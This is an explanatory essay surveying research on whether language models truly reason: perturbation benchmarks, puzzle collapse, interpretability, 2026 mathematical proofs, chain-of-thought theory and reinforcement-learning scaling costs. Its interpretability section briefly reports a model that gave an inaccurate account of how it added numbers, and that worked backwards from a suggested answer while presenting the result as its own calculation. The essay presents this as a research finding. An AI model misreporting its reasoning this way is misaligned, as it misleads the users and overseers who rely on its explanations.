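*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, makes the best-known version of the charge. It argues that a language model strings together words and phrases from its training text, using statistics about which ones go together, and has no access to their meaning, which readers supply themselves. Part of this claim is philosophical and no test could settle it, since on this view a model that answered every question correctly still wouldn't understand any of them. The testable part is that such a model should make mistakes where the wording of a text suggests one answer and its meaning suggests another.

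The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a more specific argument since the 1990s. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. A person who saw these examples would conclude that the output should equal the input. Given an odd number such as 1111, the networks returned 1110, because the part that produced the last digit had only learned to produce a 0. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that a mind needs explicit variables and rules, which these networks lacked. Transformers learn to copy easily, so this failure is out of date, but the criticism that neural networks only interpolate between their training examples is largely his.

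In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that because language models are trained to predict text, they should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. It decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. In 2024 the team repeated the test with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which decoded 92 percent of the likely sentences and 47 percent of the unlikely ones. Reasoning helped a great deal with the unlikely sentences, but a large gap remained. McCoy and colleagues found it remarkable that a next-word predictor could decode such messages at all, and they didn't mean their results as a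 dismissal.

Recall is easier to demonstrate. In 2023, Deng and colleagues hid one wrong option in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and asked models to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact text 57 percent of the time. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) treats results like this as a sign that the models had seen the test before. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites a related finding, that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". In the original experiment, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. When a model can retrieve a fact in only one direction, it looks more like the model has remembered a string of words than learned the fact.

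### School problems with altered details

The most cited test of these charges is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024). It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics questions, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems that needed the same steps as the originals. The paper also included harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of these, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and the remark is that five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total.

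The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat version) | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

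If the models had memorised GSM8K, changing the names and numbers in its problems should have lowered their scores sharply. Most lost a few points, and GPT-4o lost almost nothing. Even these small losses are doubtful, because *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in about half of the eight. Only two models seemed to depend purely on learned patterns. All 20 models were small, and the paper didn't retest the effect of irrelevant remarks.

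Those remarks are the better evidence, and they support the charge about surface features. Adding them lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 15. Almost every number in a school problem matters, so a model that has learned to use every number will usually be right. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same problem, without the remark, mostly didn't help. But some of the remarks are confusing. One question asks how much more the bread cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful adult might also subtract the donations. Testing schoolchildren on the same questions would show how much of the loss comes from misleading wording.

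Newer models are harder to distract. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded 100 problems into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models, none of them a 2026 flagship. Irrelevant sentences pushed GPT-4o mini below 80 percent of its normal accuracy but had little effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models did badly on problems with an impossible premise. An invented example is a class of 30 in which 40 pupils are absent. The models usually calculated an answer without pointing out the impossibility, although they reliably identified problems that left out a necessary number. A problem with an impossible premise looks ordinary and can still be calculated, unlike one with a missing number.

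### Putting familiar steps together

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested interpolation more directly by controlling which problems a model was trained on. One task was long multiplication, which requires only single-digit products, sums and carrying. Without special training, GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. Its accuracy was high on new problems of the sizes used in training but dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it on every intermediate step made it nearly perfect within the range of sizes used in training, but it still failed completely outside that range.

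GPT-3's wrong answers often began and ended with the right digits but had errors in the middle, because it had learned shortcuts for the two ends. In 437 × 286, for example, the last digit of the answer depends only on 7 × 6, and the leading digits of the two numbers roughly determine how the answer begins. When the whole answer was correct, the partial calculations behind it had usually appeared more often in the training data. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model was matching pieces of calculations it had seen and joining them.

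This is good evidence that GPT-3 was interpolating, especially because it did not learn a method that worked on larger numbers even with more examples, worked steps and much longer training. The evidence is weaker for transformers in general, because the researchers studied one model and a few ways of training it.

### Puzzles of increasing size

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested models that reason at length. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

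The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small puzzles but failed almost completely beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers took this as a sign that the models couldn't carry out a general procedure.

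Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus. At about ten tokens per move, the full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks would exceed the 64,000 tokens that some of the models could write. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, the player ferries pairs of actors and agents across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, but the study had counted those cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

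These objections explain part of the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers from a revised version. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well within their output limits. His program test is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall.

The abruptness of the collapse is weak evidence of pattern matching. Suppose a solver knows the right method but makes a mistake on one move in a thousand. It will complete 8 disks 77 percent of the time, 10 disks 36 percent of the time and 12 disks less than 2 percent of the time. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine such puzzles. The newer models solved larger puzzles before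 collapsing, but the researchers still treated a sudden collapse as the mark of pattern matching. They assumed that a solver following a true procedure would decline gradually, which the calculation above shows is not always the case.

The position of the first mistake is a better clue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If it were only making random slips at a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same point on average with either number of disks. Something else was therefore going wrong, although with 25 attempts at each size, the difference could be due to chance.

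The same model nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger crossings, which would fit recall or interpolation. Lawsen argues instead that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to determine, while other puzzles require a search. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), supports Lawsen's explanation, finding that a model could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the researchers kept to solvable cases. Crossings that large need a boat that holds at least four, which allows a simple routine that always works: two pairs cross and one pair returns. The three-pair puzzle, with a boat for two, is much smaller but has no such routine. The replication also found that models still struggled with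 the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they could give their moves in stages, so output limits don't fully explain those failures.

### How 2026 models do

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a test that avoids most of these problems (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). The model receives a list of randomly generated rules, each of which checks whether three particular bits out of twelve are all 1. It also receives 32 rows of bits, each with a result that depends on about half of the known rules and one unknown rule. To find the unknown rule, the model has to work out the combined effect of the known rules in each row, cancel it and see what remains. A blind guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right, and no model can have seen the answer because the rules are random.

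The researchers varied the number of known rules and tested two leading models from mid-2026, with and without the ability to run code:

| Known rules | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

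The drop without code is as steep as any in the 2025 study, even though these models are much stronger. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the models lacked a general method. A program that solves the task for 255 random rules has to contain one, so the models could evidently produce it. With 127 known rules, a model without code has to make about 2,000 separate checks in text, and a single mistake can give the wrong result for a row.

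A further experiment with smaller models supports the same conclusion. Koplow and colleagues let the models solve one step with code, then left the working program in view but stopped them from running it. Accuracy on the next step fell below 1 percent because the models couldn't reliably carry out the program themselves.

Shojaee and colleagues object to tools in such tests, much as a teacher might ban calculators. Their objection is fair if the aim is to measure what a network can do unaided. But a customer's software will normally let the model run code, so the relevant test for a customer is of the model and its tools together. The test also doesn't measure performance on problems for which nobody can write a program.

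### Evidence from inside the networks

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model follows a general method or a large set of shortcuts, so some researchers examine the computations inside the network. The clearest case is modular addition, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

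The network soon got every training pair right and nearly all others wrong, which is pure recall. Thousands of training rounds later, it began to get the other pairs right too, and eventually reached almost perfect accuracy. Researchers call this delayed change "grokking". Nanda's team found that the network had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add numbers by combining the angles, using the identity

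cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where a and b are the two numbers and w sets how far around the circle each step goes. The network does this for several values of w at once and picks the answer on which they agree. This is a general method that works for every pair on the clock, and training on examples alone produced it.

The network scored perfectly on the training pairs both before and after the change, so the researchers couldn't use that score to tell which kind of network they had. Grokking also isn't guaranteed. Dziri and colleagues kept training GPT-3 on multiplication long after it had mastered the practised sizes, at a cost of about $50,000 for one run, and it never improved on larger problems. Clock arithmetic uses a small, fixed set of numbers, and the training pairs cover the whole range, so the result doesn't show that a network would extend its method to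 larger numbers.

For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced calculations inside a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found a mix of estimation and apparent recall. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other used something like a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

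The memorised component was also active outside explicit sums, such as when the model predicted the publication year of a journal article from its volume number, which requires adding the volume number to a starting year. The researchers also found that the model used intermediate steps. When it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated a representation of Texas. When they replaced that with a representation of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. But when the model was given a suggested answer to a calculation that was too hard for it, it sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion and presented the result as if it had calculated it.

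This evidence suggests that "procedure or pattern matching" is a poor way to classify what large models do. A table of final digits is a shortcut, but it is correct for every pair of whole numbers, and the model can use it in a setting that doesn't look like arithmetic. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* reaches a similar conclusion by studying how transformers learn simplified models of language. In that study, models combine exact steps when a task has a clear structure and rely on resemblance when the next step is ambiguous.

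### The mathematics of October and November 2026

Proofs of open problems are a much harder test than school problems and puzzles. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to compute even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

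Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. There is no readable version. Alpöge's attempt to produce one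 passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Recall can't explain these results, because nobody had written the proofs before. The claim that language models only repeat their training text is therefore false. Benchmark scores could still reflect memorisation, since a model that can prove new theorems may also have memorised the answers to an old exam.

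The criticism that models rely on surface features still partly holds. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Text that merely looks like a proof therefore won't pass. But a model could suggest steps because they resemble steps in other proofs and let the software reject the bad ones. The finished proof would be sound even if the model was easily misled. Without such a check, mistakes get through. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers a day later because of a sign error, and the Xena Project found that only about 45 percent of the papers came with code that a computer could check. A correct proof also doesn't show whether the same model would ignore an irrelevant remark in a badly worded request.

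The two sides can most easily talk past each other over the charge that models only interpolate. The strong version is that a model can't solve problems that differ substantially from its training examples. The new construction for Unique Games and the 3-SAT algorithm are very hard to reconcile with that. A critic could reply that the model only combined known techniques in a new way, but most human mathematics does the same. If the charge is weakened to allow for such proofs, it no longer predicts that models will fail at anything in particular.

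The Riemann proof is weaker evidence on this point than the 3-SAT algorithm, because a person chose the direction. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started the search in an easier setting, then steered it to another where he thought two ideas could be combined. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the step into unfamiliar territory was Claude's.

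A milder form of the interpolation charge, that models become less reliable as problems become less familiar, may still be true. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 percent of its list. That rate is extraordinary for open problems, but the list consisted of questions where a wrong attempt does little harm and a right one can be recognised. If a model has one chance in a thousand of finding a proof on each independent attempt, a thousand attempts give it a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and the checker will identify it. Someone who asks for a single business plan gets one attempt and no checker. Companies also train models heavily on mathematics, so success there doesn't show how the same models would perform in a field where they had little training.

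The count of solved problems has a true zero, so ratios between counts are meaningful. If OpenAI's next model made progress on 1,100 of the same 4,000 problems, "three times as many" would be accurate. Recall could explain the result only if the earlier solutions had entered the training data. OpenAI would therefore have to exclude the 372 problems whose solutions it has already published, or the new model would get credit for remembering them.

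## More computation for each answer

A model that has learned a general procedure still has to carry it out, and a transformer applies only a fixed number of layers to each token. To work through long, unfamiliar problems, a system trained to predict text needs a way to take more steps than it has layers. It also needs a way to learn which steps lead to right answers, because people rarely write down every step. Reasoning models take the extra steps by writing a chain of thought, and they learn to use it through reinforcement learning.

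### Following a list of swaps

Put five cups labelled A to E in a row and swap them in pairs:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| 2 and 3 | A D E C B |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap. A model that writes down every row can therefore follow a list of any length if it makes no mistakes, while one that has to give the final order immediately must combine all the swaps in one pass through its layers.

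The network could combine the swaps in pairs rather than handle them one at a time. It would combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combine the results in pairs until one remained. A list of 64 swaps would take six rounds, and a list of 128 would take seven. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list will always need more rounds than the layers can carry out.

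*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how this limit changes when a transformer can write intermediate tokens. It builds on an earlier proof that one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve even if the circuits get wider as the input grows. Following swaps of five cups is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, whose circuits get slightly deeper with longer inputs. Complexity theorists widely believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer can follow swap lists of every length in one pass, whatever its parameters.

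The table shows how much intermediate text helps for an input of n tokens:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰, so not the swap list |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with very little memory (the class L) |
| About n | The swap list, and any other process with a fixed number of possible states |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in that kind of time (the class P) |

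For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, log n is about ten. If another standard conjecture holds, ten extra tokens would not be enough to decide in general whether a driver can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. About n² tokens, or a million for this input, would be enough.

These results concern what a model could compute with some choice of parameters, which training may not find. The last two rows also assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers. The limit on a single pass applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so it is less restrictive in practice than it may sound. If each round of pairing took one layer, 30 layers could in principle combine about a billion swaps. Fixed depth probably matters more for problems with no known shortcut of this kind, such as working out everything that follows from a list of if–then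 rules when each conclusion can trigger another rule.

The mathematical results of October 2026 don't affect these limits. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture concern other questions. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, as Scott Aaronson reported. None of these implies that TC⁰ equals NC¹ or that L equals P. The conjectures behind the table are still unproved but widely believed.

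### Taking the chain away

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers, most with four layers, on a version of the cup problem. The networks were trained on lists of 8 to 128 items. Each item was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a blind guess was right one time in 60.

Networks that learned to write the current order after each item solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased this text before the final answer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Networks that learned to answer directly could handle short lists, and deeper ones could handle longer lists, but accuracy collapsed once the list was too long for the network's depth. According to the team's proof, replacing the written orders with filler text can't raise this limit, because filler holds no intermediate results.

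The team also erased the chains of open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not reduce accuracy, apparently because the model can still find the important results in one pass, wherever they are. Shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the whole chain.

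The losses on mathematics problems may exaggerate how much those problems depend on a chain of reasoning. The models had learned to reason before answering, and a model trained to answer at once might do better without a chain than they did. This concern doesn't apply to the cup problem, because its theoretical limit is known.

Making the network larger is a slow way to add steps. The largest GPT-2 model, from 2019, had 48 layers, and the largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, had 126. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers runs through all its layers 10,000 times, and each pass can build on the tokens from earlier passes.

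### Learning from attempts

Imitating people is a poor way for a model to learn what to write in a chain of thought. People publish finished solutions, usually without the intermediate results, false starts and checks that a transformer would need to write out. Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids this problem by scoring the model's own attempts.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. In the standard setup, software picks 48 mathematics problems with known answers, and the model writes 16 attempts at each. It can think for about 12,000 tokens before the software inserts a sentence saying that time is up. A program then checks the final answers. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

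The software subtracts the average score for a problem from the score of each attempt at it. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 12 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0 or 16 | no effect | no effect |

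Training then changes the parameters to make every token in the better attempts more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too much at once. The updated model makes new attempts and the procedure repeats, which happened 7,400 times in the study's longest run.

Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards an attempt for reaching the right answer, whether or not it resembles anything a person has written, so in that sense it goes beyond imitation. But the training signal is weak, because a single reward covers thousands of tokens, including any mistakes the model later corrected, whereas pretraining provides a correct answer for every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining does.

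The method also requires that the model sometimes solve the problem. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing a right answer. If it never succeeds, all the scores are equal and it learns nothing from them.

### New ability or better odds

RL clearly raises scores, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 at nearly equal loss suggests. But it may do so only by making the model more likely to use methods it already had. The usual test gives the model before and after RL many attempts at each problem. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

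pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and RL changes the model's chances as follows:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The score on a single attempt has almost tripled, but the model can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that open-weight models trained with RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images did better than their starting models on one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem.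 Another RL model was nearly 30 points ahead of its base model on one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' late successes, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest school problems the models had solved. A base model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL doesn't teach models fundamentally new ways to reason. Training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning, however, did let it solve more problems than before.

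One reply is that the RL runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The run took 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). According to a summary by Khatri and colleagues, the longer training produced solution strategies that the base model lacked.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a different remedy, which finds problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies RL. The method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families. This fits Yue and colleagues' view, since the new ideas came from the teacher. A company with the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, so it would need human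 experts or much longer computations by its own model.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the same training can raise pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, on some tasks and lower it on others. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics tests, its one-attempt score rose while its pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the one-attempt score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 rose from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark.

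The researchers compared the model's strategies before and after RL, using 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the later responses used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 earlier responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later ones used binary search, which is faster.

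However, sixteen responses are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model used binary search 5 percent of the time, the researchers would have had a 44 percent chance of missing it. Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which RL only changes how often the AI picks each strategy it already has. The AI solves more problems within a given number of attempts when RL favours rare but useful strategies, and fewer when RL suppresses them.

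The distinction between gaining a new ability and using an existing one more reliably becomes less useful on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the task about once in 10^30 attempts, too rarely for any experiment to find a solution among its outputs. If RL raises the success rate to 99 percent per step, the model completes the task 37 percent of the time. The base model could already do each step, but users will see the trained model complete a task that the base model could not complete in practice. RL could achieve this by rewarding short tasks first and longer ones later, since the model would almost never complete the full task at the start.

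The experiments are good evidence that short RL runs on small models mostly rearrange existing abilities. They don't show how much ability can be gained from much longer runs with larger models and tasks of increasing length, which is closer to what the leading companies do.

### The curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how success rises with RL compute. They fitted this S-curve:

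R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C. R₀ is the share before training, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the team's main comparison, the best method had a ceiling of 61 percent. The other numbers in this example are invented: R₀ is 30 percent, M is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.

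| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.8% | |
| 1,000 | 45.5% | 12.7 points |
| 10,000 | 58.2% | 12.7 points |
| 100,000 | 60.7% | 2.5 points |

In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Researchers therefore usually plot such results against the logarithm of compute, which makes this part of the curve nearly straight. On an ordinary axis, the first three rows of the table would bunch up at the left edge. The logarithmic chart shows the trend more clearly but makes it easy to overlook how much compute each gain took. The two gains of 12.7 points look identical on it, although one took 900 extra GPU-hours and the other 9,000.

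The real curves were predictable over a short range. The team fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. That is only a doubling of compute, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues made forecasts over a similar range for other kinds of task, and these forecasts were accurate for mathematics but less accurate for programming and planning. One of their two runs kept improving in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, while the other began to level off.

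Changes to the training setup can raise RL's ceiling. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model, using a sixth of the RL compute, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one. A better base model can therefore make later RL more productive, so pretraining and RL don't simply compete for chips.

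### The curve for longer answers

Developers can also use more compute after training. The model can write a longer chain of thought, or make several attempts and choose among them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes this as a shift in strategy that developers made after they had trouble scaling up training runs following GPT-4.

Ord compared the two uses of compute with charts that OpenAI published when it released o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord found similar slopes for test-time compute with other models and on visual puzzles.

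Odds make these gains easier to compare. Going from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of success by 16, and going from 33 to 66 percent multiplies them by about four. So ten times the test-time compute multiplied the odds by four, and ten times the RL compute multiplied them by two. A later chart covering o1 to o3 shows nearly the same rate for RL. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

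Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that these figures are based on little evidence. The slopes come from a handful of points, and OpenAI removed the compute figures from the axes of its original charts. RL methods have probably also improved since then. For example, Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as steeply with compute as an older standard one, although at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. If the RL slope doubled, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times as much.

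*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that longer answers stop improving scores past a certain number of tokens, for models from every period it covers. Models trained with more compute score higher at any budget per answer. To get the same score with a tenth of the training compute, a developer has to use about 25 times as much compute on each answer, and even more on harder and longer tasks.

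### Who pays for long answers

Ord worries mainly about the running cost, because a company pays for training once but pays for a long answer every time a customer asks for one. He estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1 percent more to train, and that most of their gains came from chains of thought about 30 times as long.

The RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero also used little compute, 3.75 percent as much as its pretraining by Khatri and colleagues' figures. Ord supposes that the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raised total compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. RL can't keep growing tenfold for long while adding so little to the total. He roughly estimates that RL compute would have to grow another millionfold to match the improvement from one numbered GPT model to the next. He concludes that most further gains from reasoning will have to come from longer answers,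 which customers must pay for. According to the summary of another of his essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, the cost of AI agents' work may be rising even faster than the length of their tasks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a higher bill can have two different causes. Suppose a one-hour job costs $3 with a model and $100 with a person. If the model's successor does a ten-hour job for $30, the cost per task has risen tenfold, but it is still 3 percent of what a person would charge. This can continue as long as customers have larger jobs. If the successor instead needs $30 for the original one-hour job, its cost has risen to 30 percent of the person's. A second tenfold increase would bring it to $300, three times what the person charges.

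Redwood Research later used METR's public data on software tasks to check which of these had happened. It estimated the cost of each successful run from its token count and divided that by the cost of human labour. For tasks about as long as a model's time horizon, recent models cost around 3 percent as much as people, and that share had not risen from one model to the next. When Redwood counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 as much as human labour, the time horizon still doubled about every three months.

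The same analysis explains why Ord found rising costs. He divided the budget a model needed to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon. But that budget has to cover successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so his method overstates the hourly cost. GPT-5's median cost on successful tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, whereas Ord's method required a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range.

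The 3 percent figure probably understates the average cost of a job, because models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. It also leaves out the cost of having someone check the work. But these problems don't explain why the share stayed level as the tasks got longer. For METR's software tasks, there is fairly strong evidence that most of the recent progress didn't come from companies spending a growing share of what a human would cost.

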